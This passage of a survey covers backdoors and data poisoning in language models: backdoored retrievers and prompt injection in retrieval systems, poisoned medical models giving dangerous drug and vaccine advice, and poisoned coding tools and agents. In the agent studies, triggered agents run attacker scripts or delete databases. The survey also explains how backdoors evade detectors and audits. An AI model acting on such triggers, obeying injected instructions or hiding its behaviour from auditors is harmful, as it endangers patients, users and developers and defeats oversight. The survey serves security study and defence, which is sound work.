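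Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared a backdoored retriever with planted documents. The trigger was the question's topic. The attacker wanted the assistant to recommend a link when asked about Alzheimer's disease, and to advertise a food delivery service when asked about nutrition. In one version of the attack, the attacker only added a few documents with hidden instructions to the collection. In the other, the attacker added one such document and also poisoned the examples the victim used to fine-tune the retriever. The table gives the ASR when Llama 3 answered from the top five retrieved documents.

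| Topic and collection | Planted documents only | Backdoored retriever and one planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 3,633 medical documents | 86% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, over 5 million general documents | 61% | 100% |
| Nutrition, medical documents | 25% | 96% |
| Nutrition, general documents | 25% | 100% |

The backdoor helped most with nutrition, the broader topic. Nearly all questions about Alzheimer's name the disease, so a planted document can match them without any tampering with the retriever. Questions about nutrition share no such word, and a single document can hardly resemble them all, but an attacker can train the retriever to connect the whole subject with one document. The attack did not noticeably affect the retriever's precision on other questions.

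The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor. The planted documents were topical passages written by ChatGPT, and an attacker who optimised them for a known retriever, as in *Phantom*, might narrow the gap. The backdoor also required more of the victim, who had to fine-tune on the attacker's examples as well as index the attacker's document.

A backdoored retriever can deliver the attacker's document, but the attack works only if the language model follows the instruction in it. Vicuna, an older model, often did not follow it. When Vicuna answered questions about Alzheimer's from ten medical documents, the attack success rate was 17% with the backdoor and 19% without it, even though the backdoored retriever ranked the attacker's document first every time.

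*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs no planted document. The attacker publishes a backdoored retriever on a model hub, and the victim uses it with a clean language model and a clean document collection. The study tested the attack on a search agent, which is harder to attack in one respect because it writes new queries during the search that the attacker can't control. But this agent sent the user's original question to the retriever along with each new query, so a trigger in the question was present in every round. A system that sent only the new queries might lose the trigger, but the study did not test one.

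In the first attack, the trigger made the retriever favour irrelevant documents over useful ones. Answers' F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points, depending on the retriever, the trigger and the set of questions. Two of the three triggers were everyday words. On 90 unaltered questions that happened to contain one of those words, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever, so users can activate this backdoor without the attacker's help.

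On questions that did not contain the trigger, the backdoored retrievers scored within two points of the originals. But one trigger was a common question word that would appear in almost any realistic test set, so a buyer who compared that retriever with the original on ordinary questions might well see a difference.

The second attack promoted one existing document, an encyclopedia entry on Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question was about. For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, the entry appeared in the top three results in every round of searching. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched for about one extra round without making up the loss. The entry also appeared for about 2% of questions without the trigger, but the original retrievers never returned it. An operator could notice this by counting which documents appear most often for unrelated questions.

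Because the cathedral has nothing to do with the questions, the experiment shows that an attacker can displace good evidence. It does not show whether the agent would repeat a claim from a relevant but misleading page, which is the greater worry on the web because an attacker can write the page.

The third attack kept the agent searching. At its strongest setting, it increased search rounds by 78–88% and waiting time by 80–126%, and made the answers worse. The company running the agent pays for the extra computing, so an attacker could use this payload to target the company as much as its users.

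Retraining a retriever on clean data did little to remove the backdoor. After five passes over 27,500 clean examples, F1 on one set of triggered questions was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can make the backdoor harder to detect by running a weak version of a published removal method on their own retriever. The attack still worked afterward, and one well-known detector's score fell from 46.5 to 29.3 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 50 is perfect detection, so the backdoor was only partly hidden.

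### Assistants that read private files or act on pages

Companies use the same combination of retriever and language model to search their own documents. *RAGLeak* (2026) puts a backdoor in the model that writes the answers, not in the retriever. When a question contains the trigger, the model replies with an encoded copy of the retrieved documents. An attacker must be able to ask the assistant questions or see its answers to exploit this, so assistants that answer customers' questions from internal files are the most exposed.

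A backdoor like this can also weaken a model when the trigger is absent. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) tested ordinary prompt injections on a small model before and after planting a backdoor that made it copy out retrieved text. On medical exam questions, three injections had success rates of 0.2% to 1.0% beforehand and 16.0% to 19.4% afterward. This is probably because the poisoned examples had taught the model to repeat whatever it retrieved. The added weakness is bad for the deployer, but testers can find it without guessing the trigger.

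For browsing assistants, a backdoor combined with a prompt injection is probably more serious than either alone. Developers increasingly train models to prioritize their operator's instructions over text on a web page. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* reports that a backdoor can defeat this training, making a model follow an injected instruction when the trigger accompanies it. *BackdoorAgent* found that triggers arriving through tools or the environment dominated in agents that, like browsing assistants, repeatedly act and observe the result.

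None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a live web search product. Xu and colleagues ran their retrievers locally on standard question sets and state that no production system was involved. The closest case is *Phantom*, which worked against Chat-with-RTX, a commercial NVIDIA product that answers from a collection of documents. That attack did not tamper with a model. Large search engines use many signals besides one retriever's score, and it is unclear how much of a backdoor's effect on a retriever would remain in their results.

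### A small bias in many answers

Of the factors that determine expected harm, search mainly increases the number of times people encounter the trigger. The harm from each answer is usually small, since most questions are not about anything dangerous. Search is unusual in that a bias can affect many people while appearing in only a tiny share of all answers.

If an assistant answered 100 million questions a day and one in 10,000 concerned the attacker's topic, a backdoor that slanted 40% of the answers on that topic would affect 4,000 answers a day. That percentage is about the rate in the experiment with 52 poisoned examples.

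- Questions on the topic: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 a day
- Slanted answers: 10,000 × 0.40 = 4,000 a day, or about 1.5 million a year
- Share of all answers: 0.004%

An auditor who read 5,000 randomly chosen answers would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one slanted answer. That answer would probably look like an ordinary critical opinion, because clean models give those too. Users would also struggle to notice the slant, since each sees one plausible answer and has nothing to compare it with.

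An audit organised by topic is far more effective. If the auditor asks 20 questions about the topic that triggers the backdoor, the chance that none of the answers is slanted is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Covering 10,000 topics this way takes 200,000 questions, which a company can generate and grade automatically before each release. Milder effects would still be hard to detect. On abortion, where negative answers rose from 10% to 32%, 20 questions would give about two negative answers from a clean model and six from the backdoored one. Across thousands of topics, some without a backdoor would show a gap that large by chance. An attacker could also narrow the trigger, for example to one topic in one language, so that an audit by topic alone would miss it.

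### Citations, rival products and fresh pages

Search assistants have some protection that a chatbot answering from memory lacks, because they usually show their sources and readers can check the answer against them. This helps only the readers who check, but the company can automatically check every answer by having a separate model compare each claim with the page cited for it.

If the backdoor is in the model that writes the answer, the answer may contradict the pages it cites or contain a link that none of them supports. Comparing the answer with those pages can catch this. If the backdoor is in the retriever, the answer may accurately reflect a badly chosen page, and the reader can't tell from the citations that better pages existed. To detect this, the operator has to run the same question through a second retriever and compare the pages that each one returns.

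Users can compare assistants, and a slant that appears in only one of several is easier for journalists and researchers to spot. The comparison is less useful if the assistants share a base model or a retriever, because they would then share the backdoor too.

Fresh pages can also contradict the output of a backdoored language model. If a model is trained to disparage a company, some of the current articles it retrieves will contradict its criticism. This probably weakens a slant based on false facts more than one based on tone or the selection of facts. Yan and colleagues tested their model without retrieval, so the size of the effect is unknown. Fresh pages don't help against a backdoored retriever, because the retriever selects which pages the language model receives.

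## Backdoors in healthcare

A backdoor in a hospital's model would reach fewer people than one in a search assistant, but it could harm each of them more, because one wrong drug or missed diagnosis can seriously injure a patient. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a clinician checks the model's output before it affects care.

### What language models do in care, and what clinicians check

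Hospitals use language models to draft progress notes and discharge instructions, sort incoming messages and turn free text into structured data for other systems, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (September 2025). They described these uses as supervised pilots, although the major vendors of electronic health records had begun to build such features into their products. Most reported results came from the vendors, and large independent evaluations were scarce.

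Patients and doctors also use language models more directly. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* mentions software in the patient portal MyChart that drafts doctors' replies to patients' questions. Carew, a medical reviewer, recommends specialised assistants such as OpenEvidence as a supplement to traditional reference databases.

A clinician's check works better for some of these uses than for others.

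| Use | Who would normally check the output | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of a visit note | The clinician who saw the patient | A small change to a dose or date |
| Summary of a long record | The clinician who reads it in place of the record | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Suggested diagnosis, test or drug | The clinician who makes the decision | A plausible suggestion that is wrong for this patient |
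| Draft reply to a patient | The clinician who sends it | An error in a reply that looks routine |
| Sorting messages by urgency | Whoever eventually opens the message | An urgent message that the model ranked low |
| Answer given directly to a patient | Nobody with medical training | Any error |

Clinicians who use these tools already have many ordinary errors to catch. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency-department discharge summaries written by GPT-4. Only 33% were free of errors, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Newer models probably do better.

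However, doctors don't always follow a model's suggestions. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, a language model working alone reached 90% accuracy on diagnostic cases, but the physicians who could consult it were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Doctors who ignore much of a model's good advice may also ignore some of its bad advice, though the trial did not test this. Artsi and colleagues worry instead that doctors will follow a model's advice too readily, because the physicians with the model tended to settle on a narrower list of possible diagnoses.

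### Triggers that are already in the record

Medical records are full of drug names, diagnosis codes, ages and other details that could serve as triggers. An attacker wouldn't have to insert them, because staff enter them during ordinary care. A diagnosis code always appears in the same form, so a model could learn it as a trigger as easily as the rare strings used in laboratory experiments, and unlike those strings, it wouldn't look odd to a reader.

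A backdoor is harder to recognise when its trigger is a drug name or a patient's age. One sign of a backdoor is that the answer depends on something that should make no difference, but these details often should change the advice. A tester who finds that a model gives different advice for patients on one drug still has to know the right treatment to tell whether the advice is wrong.

Ordinary models respond to demographic details even though these are often irrelevant to a decision. Artsi and colleagues describe a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient profiles but the same clinical details. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. A backdoor triggered by a demographic detail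 could easily be mistaken for this kind of bias. A hospital that measured and corrected these differences would reduce the harm from either, even without knowing which was the cause.

A backdoor is harder to plant when its trigger is a common detail, because clean training data contain that detail too. In the experiments where 250 documents were enough, clean text practically never contained the trigger. If the trigger is a widely used drug, thousands of correct examples train the model to give the right advice about it, which weakens the effect of the poisoned ones. If the drug is rare, there are far fewer correct examples to overcome, but the backdoor affects fewer patients.

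A rare trigger would also be hard to notice. If a hospital's model writes 10,000 discharge summaries a month, one in 2,000 mentions the drug that acts as the trigger, and the payload appears in 60% of those, about three summaries a month would contain the payload.

- Summaries with the trigger: 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 a month
- Summaries with the payload: 5 × 0.60 = 3 a month

If the model otherwise made errors as often as GPT-4 did in the study above, about 6,700 summaries a month would have some other problem. A clinician who spotted one of the three planted errors would probably correct it and move on. The hospital would notice the pattern only if it recorded corrections and compared them across patients.

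Few medical experiments have used a true trigger. An early example, BadCLM (2024), planted a backdoor in a model that used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die. The model output only a prediction, so the attack did not have to produce a convincing explanation. Other early work inserted false information without a trigger. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, whose makers edited an open-weight model to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face to show that people might download it unknowingly.

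### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In the best-known medical study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated poisoning The Pile, a public collection of text used to pretrain language models. Much of its medical text comes from research papers, but Artsi and colleagues report that 27.4% of its medical concepts come from unmoderated sources.

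The team had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and mixed them directly into the training data, so the experiment shows what such articles do once they are in a corpus, not how easily they get there. The team trained its models from scratch. According to the study's supplement, the smaller models had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens of text, and the larger ones had four billion weights and were trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The team did not poison GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works, wrote that the attack targeted them.

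In the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. Alber and colleagues also tried smaller shares, and 0.001% was the smallest that significantly increased harmful output. In a passage that Tangermann quotes, they say this share amounted to 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate and raised harmful content by 4.8%. People judged the harm by reading hundreds of passages from the poisoned and clean models.

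The evidence for the smallest dose is fairly weak. Carew reports a p-value of 0.038, so a difference this large would turn up by chance in about one in 26 experiments even if the poison had no effect. In addition, many of the vaccine prompts asked the model to continue a sentence about risks, dangers or side effects, which makes an alarming answer more likely than an ordinary question would.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, partly because those tests are mostly exam questions with fixed answers and don't measure whether a model's free-text answers could hurt someone. Models this small also probably score only a little above guessing on such exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

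This attack is topic-targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, because it has no trigger and a tester who asked about vaccines could also see the false claims. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects the attack had not targeted, which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would try to avoid.

TechSpot also quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the false articles must make up the same share of a larger corpus. The research on near-constant numbers of poisoned documents might suggest that far fewer would be enough, but its triggers did not appear in clean text, whereas false articles about vaccines have to compete with the plentiful accurate writing in any large corpus.

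### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a way to detect harmful answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as two concepts and the relationship between them, such as a drug, "may treat" and a disease. Theirs contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships that a program had collected from research papers. The check has three main steps:

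1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from the model's answer and writes each one in the same three-part form.
2. A smaller model matches the terms to the closest concepts in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks for the claim in the graph. If the claim is negative, such as that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke, the program reverses the result.

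The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Artsi and colleagues give the second figure as 81.3%, but only 80.3% fits the combined score that both sources report.

The check would perform worse in practice than these figures suggest, because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%, and the three numbers imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In a product that gave 10,000 answers, of which 100 were harmful, the check would flag 92 harmful answers and about 5,500 harmless ones. The published figures imply that the check flagged only about 22% of harmless passages when people, rather than GPT-4, extracted the claims. Better extraction could therefore help a lot, though even 22% is too high for a busy clinic.

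NYU Langone says the check runs on consumer-grade hardware. That may be true of the lookup, but the version that produced the published results depended on GPT-4, which runs on its vendor's servers. A hospital using that version would also have to trust this second model.

Three conventional defences did not significantly reduce harmful output: telling the models to follow the best medical evidence, giving them relevant research abstracts to read, and fine-tuning them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The team calls these tests rudimentary. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two defences may work better in a finished product.

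A knowledge graph can show that a claim contradicts general medical knowledge, but it is much less useful for judging whether advice suits a particular patient. For example, "This patient should have an MRI scan" may contain no false claim, even if the scan is pointless.

### Fine-tuning on altered answers to patient notes

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study at the US National Library of Medicine, examined advice about particular patients. It used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized records from real intensive-care patients. GPT-4 shortened the notes, then wrote a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions about each patient: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to give, and which tests to order.

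The team fine-tuned several models on 1,000 of the notes, paired with either the normal or the harmful answers, and tested them on the remaining 200. The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation.

| Model and training answers | Covid-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clean | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
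| GPT-4, clean | 99.5% | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4, poisoned | 2.5% | 77.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, clean | 100.0% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

The poisoned models also recommended ultrasounds, X-rays and CT scans more often. They behaved similarly on patient summaries from published case reports, so the effect was not limited to one hospital's notes.

The harmful answers came with fluent justifications. Some recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, and others recommended MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from harmful ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure is presumably the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 identified.

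As in the study by Alber and colleagues, there was no separate trigger. The models gave bad advice whenever someone asked one of the three questions, so a hospital could find the problem by running a few dozen ordinary notes through the model. The hospital would need a baseline for comparison, though. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8.0%, so a low rate does not by itself prove tampering.

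Conventional software could block some of these payloads. Many hospitals already use programs that check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. These programs rely on curated databases rather than a language model, so a backdoor in a model would not affect them. In a comparison that Artsi and colleagues describe, three such programs together identified 280 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80. However, such programs would not detect that a model had persuaded a doctor to withhold a vaccine or order an unnecessary scan.

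#### Exam scores and changes in the weights

Poisoning mostly had little effect on medical benchmark scores, as Yang and colleagues say, but their results show some real losses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each task and tested it on three sets of medical questions. In seven of the nine comparisons, the clean and poisoned versions scored within about three percentage points of each other. The version poisoned on drugs scored 61.2% on one set, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart, a gap of about three standard errors. The version poisoned on vaccines scored 69.9% on another set, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap of almost four standard errors. These drops are unlikely to be chance, but a hospital with only the poisoned model would have no clean version to compare it with.

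Yang and colleagues examined the adapters from fine-tuning Llama-3.3 and found that those trained on more poisoned data tended to have larger weights. Here too, it is hard to tell which weights are unusually large without a clean adapter trained in the same way. Shrinking the largest weights cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72% but reduced it less on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

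Rewording the prompts helped more. When each model paraphrased its own inputs, the attack success rate of the poisoned version fell by an average of 42.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16.9 points for Llama-3.3. An attacker who expects this defence can weaken it by training on paraphrased prompts, which cut the average reduction to 10.5 points for GPT-4o and eliminated it for Llama-3.3.

#### How much poison the attack needed

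The attack required a lot of poisoned data. Its effect grew as harmful answers replaced more of the normal ones in the training set. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 750 of the 1,000 notes (75%) were poisoned, but for vaccines and ultrasounds it was still growing beyond that point.

Yang and colleagues think that complex medical tasks need more poisoned data than simple ones. The lack of a trigger probably matters at least as much. When half of the training set is poisoned, half of the answers recommend the vaccine and half advise against it, and the notes contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. With a trigger, the model could learn one answer for notes that contain it and another for the rest. The study is therefore poor evidence that a true medical backdoor would need hundreds of examples.

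An outsider is unlikely to replace three quarters of a hospital's training data. The result is more relevant to an attacker who fine-tunes a medical model and offers it for download, since that attacker can poison all of the training data. A company that sells a product built on a clean model may not need to train anything to manipulate its answers. In the same study, a hidden instruction in GPT-4o's prompt cut its vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5%.

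### Poisoning by hospital insiders

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on hospital staff as potential attackers. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators handle records that may later be used to train a model. They could add false examples during their normal work, without access to the model or its code.

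The paper reviews 41 earlier security studies and presents eight hypothetical attacks. These two parts deserve different amounts of trust. It concludes from the earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare system regardless of the size of the training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%.

Most of the experiments behind that claim had little to do with healthcare. For medical images, the paper's evidence summary cites *BadNets*, the study with the stickers on stop signs, and lists its test conditions as general image benchmarks and "some medical imaging datasets". For clinical documentation and diagnosis, it cites a study of poisoned instruction tuning on standard language data. These experiments give good reason to think medical models are vulnerable too, but they don't measure how many samples a medical attack needs.

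The two medical studies above do not support a general figure of 100 to 500 poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues needed about 750 poisoned notes out of 1,000 before the effect levelled off for some tasks, and the effect depended on the proportion of bad answers. Alber and colleagues used 2,000 articles to raise harmful content by 4.8%. These results show that a fixed number of samples is the wrong rule when clean data contradict the poison, but they don't refute the figure for backdoors with a trigger, because neither study used one.

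That problem affects some of the paper's scenarios. In one, an insider adds about 250 false images to a million so that a radiology model misses pneumonia in one demographic group. If that group accounts for a tenth of the images, the model will also train on roughly 100,000 genuine ones from it. The 250 false images probably wouldn't outweigh these unless the false ones also shared some rarer feature.

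The other scenarios include a poisoned commercial model that dozens of hospitals adapt, a biased system for allocating transplant organs, and a plot in which 200 to 500 people pose as patients for 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the fake patients would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but the plot would require hundreds of people to keep a secret for more than a year. They state that none of the eight scenarios describes a documented incident, and they rate their confidence as medium in five and low in three, including the fake patients and the transplant system.

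The paper's estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed are also expert judgments. The usual range is 6 to 12 months in the summary, 6 to 24 months in one part of the results and often more than 12 to 24 months in the conclusion. Nobody has measured these delays, but slow detection is plausible, especially for transplants, where results take years to appear and US hospitals perform only about 40,000 operations a year.

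Insiders still deserve attention because they avoid the main obstacle to poisoning a model through the web, which is getting a crawler to find the text. A hospital's fine-tuning set may also contain only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred false ones could make up a large share. However, record systems usually log who entered what, and colleagues who use a false record to treat a patient may notice that it is wrong. The attack also works only if the hospital or its supplier trains a model on those records.

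An insider may find it easier to edit a patient's record than to poison training data. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers gave nine leading models more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims as true when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes. Someone who can edit a patient's record can therefore mislead an ordinary model about that patient. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly describes prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. However, an attacker would have to alter each patient's record separately, while a backdoor would affect every patient whose record contained the trigger.

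### Privacy and medical-device rules

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can make poisoning attacks harder to detect. To find a pattern of false records or bad advice, a hospital has to compare data from many patients, sometimes including patients at other hospitals. The US health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both set conditions on such analysis. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large searches through identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

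Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model, makes the problem worse. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the weights, which a central system combines. This protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the data behind a suspicious change. The central system can limit the influence of unusual changes, but Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers kept their changes within the normal range.

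The argument is more convincing as a description of how cautious hospitals behave than as a claim about the law. In the paper's words, the obstacles are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". HIPAA allows hospitals to use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as getting ethics approval or removing patients' identities. The GDPR allows some processing for legitimate security interests. A hospital can therefore look for poisoned data if it sets up a formal process and documents its reasons.

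The same rules also protect patient records from exposure, and because they limit access, they probably also reduce the number of insiders who could tamper with the records. Some useful checks need very little patient data and don't require anyone to search identifiable records for suspicious patients. A hospital can test a model on invented patients who differ in only one detail, such as a drug or an age. It can also record which employee or system supplied each training example, so it can trace and remove bad data later.

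Artsi and colleagues note that a tool which suggests a diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device in the United States and Europe, but that regulators have not set clear standards for validating and monitoring language models. It is also unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is liable when a model's advice injures someone.

Abtahi and colleagues point out that US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to plan for software changes and monitor performance, but focuses on gradual decline rather than deliberate attacks. Monitoring average performance may miss a backdoor that affects only a handful of patients. They say that European law also lacks specific requirements to test medical AI against attackers. However, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against manipulated training data "where appropriate",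 although it does not specify which tests developers must run.

The paper recommends that regulators require tests for poisoning before a product goes on sale, monitoring afterwards, and reports of suspected attacks. One early opportunity is the European Health Data Space, a project to connect health data for about 450 million people in the EU's 27 member states. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed measures to implement it, and these could include security requirements for models trained on the shared data.

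## Backdoors in software development

A coding model with a backdoor may write a flaw into a product and so expose the people who use it, or it may act as an agent and attack the developer's own machine. Programmers can check a model's code before it reaches users, just as clinicians usually see a medical model's output before it affects a patient. But many programmers now work with coding agents, which may run commands before anyone has read them.

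### From the trigger to the damage

Suppose a coding model has a backdoor whose trigger is the name of a web library. A programmer whose project uses that library asks for a page where customers can look up their orders. The page works, but the model has left out the check that stops one customer from opening another's orders. The programmer merges the code into the company's shared copy, and the company later releases it. The attacker knows the flaw and can search the web for sites that have it. No harm occurs before the release, so a test, a scanner or a reviewer may have weeks to find the missing check.

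An attack on the developer's machine gives far less warning. Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, for instance, fetched and ran an attacker's script when they encountered the trigger. Such a script runs with the developer's access, which often includes source code, passwords and keys to cloud services. It can finish in seconds without changing the code, so someone who reviews the agent's work afterwards may find nothing wrong.

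| | Flaw in the product | Attack on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Insecure lines in working code | A command that the agent runs |
| Who suffers first | The product's users | The developer and the employer |
| Time before harm | Days to years | Seconds |
| Where review can stop it | Before merging, before release, or later through an update | Only before the command runs |

One harm can lead to the other. A developer's machine may hold the credentials for publishing a software package, and an attacker who steals them can send malicious code to everyone who installs the package. Software stands out for harm per effect, the last factor in the chain for expected harm, because a single flaw in a popular product exposes all of its users.

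### Poisoned code suggestions

Research on this threat began with tools that complete a line of code as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster and colleagues trained two such tools on 2,800 popular Python projects and usually between 800 and 2,400 poisoned files. They wanted the tools to recommend a weak encryption mode, an obsolete security protocol, or too few repetitions of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key.

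Some of the attacks applied to every project. Others targeted one project, and their trigger was names or comments that recur throughout its files. These targeted attacks needed up to 6,000 poisoned files. The table shows how often the tool based on GPT-2, an early language model, ranked the insecure option first.

| Insecure option | Clean tool | Attack on all projects | Targeted attack, chosen project | Targeted attack, other projects |
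|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Obsolete protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few repetitions | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The targeted attacks also affected other projects, where about a quarter of the top suggestions were insecure. Attackers who could retrain the finished model themselves did much better, making 70% to 74% of top suggestions insecure in the chosen project but less than 1% elsewhere. The encryption attack mostly failed on the second tool, which used an older design.

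Poisoning the data did not reduce the tools' general accuracy. Schuster and colleagues tried two methods of finding the poisoned files and gave the defender examples from the attacker's own set, but the methods still wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files. A programmer might not have found the suggestions odd, because two of the three real projects in the team's case studies already contained encryption mistakes.

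These poisoned files contained openly insecure code, which a scanner could remove before training. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to evade such scanners. One hides the insecure code in comments and documentation, which scanners usually ignore but models learn from. The other, also called TrojanPuzzle, does the same but leaves out the most suspicious part of the insecure code and trains the model to supply it from the surrounding code.

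The team fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned, and tried to plant four kinds of flaw. It counted an attack as successful if any of several suggestions for the same prompt contained the flaw.

| Poisoned files | Any of 10 suggestions | Any of 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Openly insecure code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| Insecure code in comments | 41.3% | 54.6% |
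| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

A programmer who accepts the first suggestion would encounter the flaw less often than this. The team also reported results for the best of three settings for how randomly the model picks words. Before the attack, the model already produced one of the four flaws within ten suggestions for 12.5% of prompts.

Doubling the clean data while keeping the same 160 poisoned files lowered the ten-suggestion rates only slightly, to between 20.0% and 36.3%. This fits the later finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. A model almost eight times larger was slightly harder to poison, which is further evidence against a general rule that larger models are more vulnerable.

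The hardest flaw to plant was also the rarest. The team found it only seven times in 18,310 public projects. If that pattern is general, the easiest flaws to plant are mistakes that programmers often make anyway. Such mistakes arouse little suspicion, but scanners are also best at detecting them.

### Triggers in adapters for code generation

An attacker who publishes an adapter controls all of its training data, so they don't need to hide poisoned files. Fine-tuning a model to write exploitable code is also cheap, as Paxton-Fear's experiment showed.

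A preprint posted in July 2026 examined which triggers work best in such adapters. The researchers fine-tuned a code model with 350 million weights on 17,715 Python functions. The triggers were either comments that a programmer might write or changes to the structure of the code, such as renaming a variable or adding lines that never run. The payloads were fixed lines of malicious code. In the table, a false activation is a payload that appeared without a trigger.

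| Share of examples poisoned | Comments: ASR | Comments: false activations | Structure: ASR | Structure: false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 28.0% |

Comments were a better trigger for an attacker than the structural trigger. At a 1% poisoning rate, they usually activated the backdoor and rarely did so by accident. At 5%, the adapter with the structural trigger inserted malicious lines into a sixth of ordinary functions, and users would soon abandon an adapter that did this.

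The preprint argues that structural triggers teach the model to produce the payload whenever code looks odd. Adapters trained on one structural change did often produce a payload in response to a different one. However, the preprint gives no false-activation rate for these adapters. One of them produced a payload 45% to 49% of the time for every structural change tested, including the one it was trained on, so it may have done so with any code.

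The comment triggers may also be less reliable than the table suggests. In a separate test they succeeded only 5% to 10% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a difference in how they inserted the comments. Real programmers put comments in many different places. The preprint also gives a total of 61 trained models, but the ones it lists add up to 51.

The researchers removed all the comment backdoors by resetting 10 of the adapter's 80 parts, without making the model worse at predicting clean code. They chose the parts by comparing the poisoned adapter with a clean one trained on the same data. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger would not have that clean version.

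### Agents that write and run code

Because an agent works through a task in steps, an attacker has more places to interfere. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024), an early study of the problem, classified attacks by their outcome and the location of the trigger. It found every form effective on two collections of agent tasks, AgentInstruct and ToolBench.

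*BackdoorAgent*, introduced earlier, includes a test of agents that write and run programs. The payload was a destructive operation, such as deleting a database, during what looked like normal programming. The table shows the ASR for attacks on the agent's plan, the memory it retrieves text from, and its tools. Where the test included several attacks of one type, the table gives the lowest and highest rates.

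| Model | Tasks solved without an attack | Plan | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
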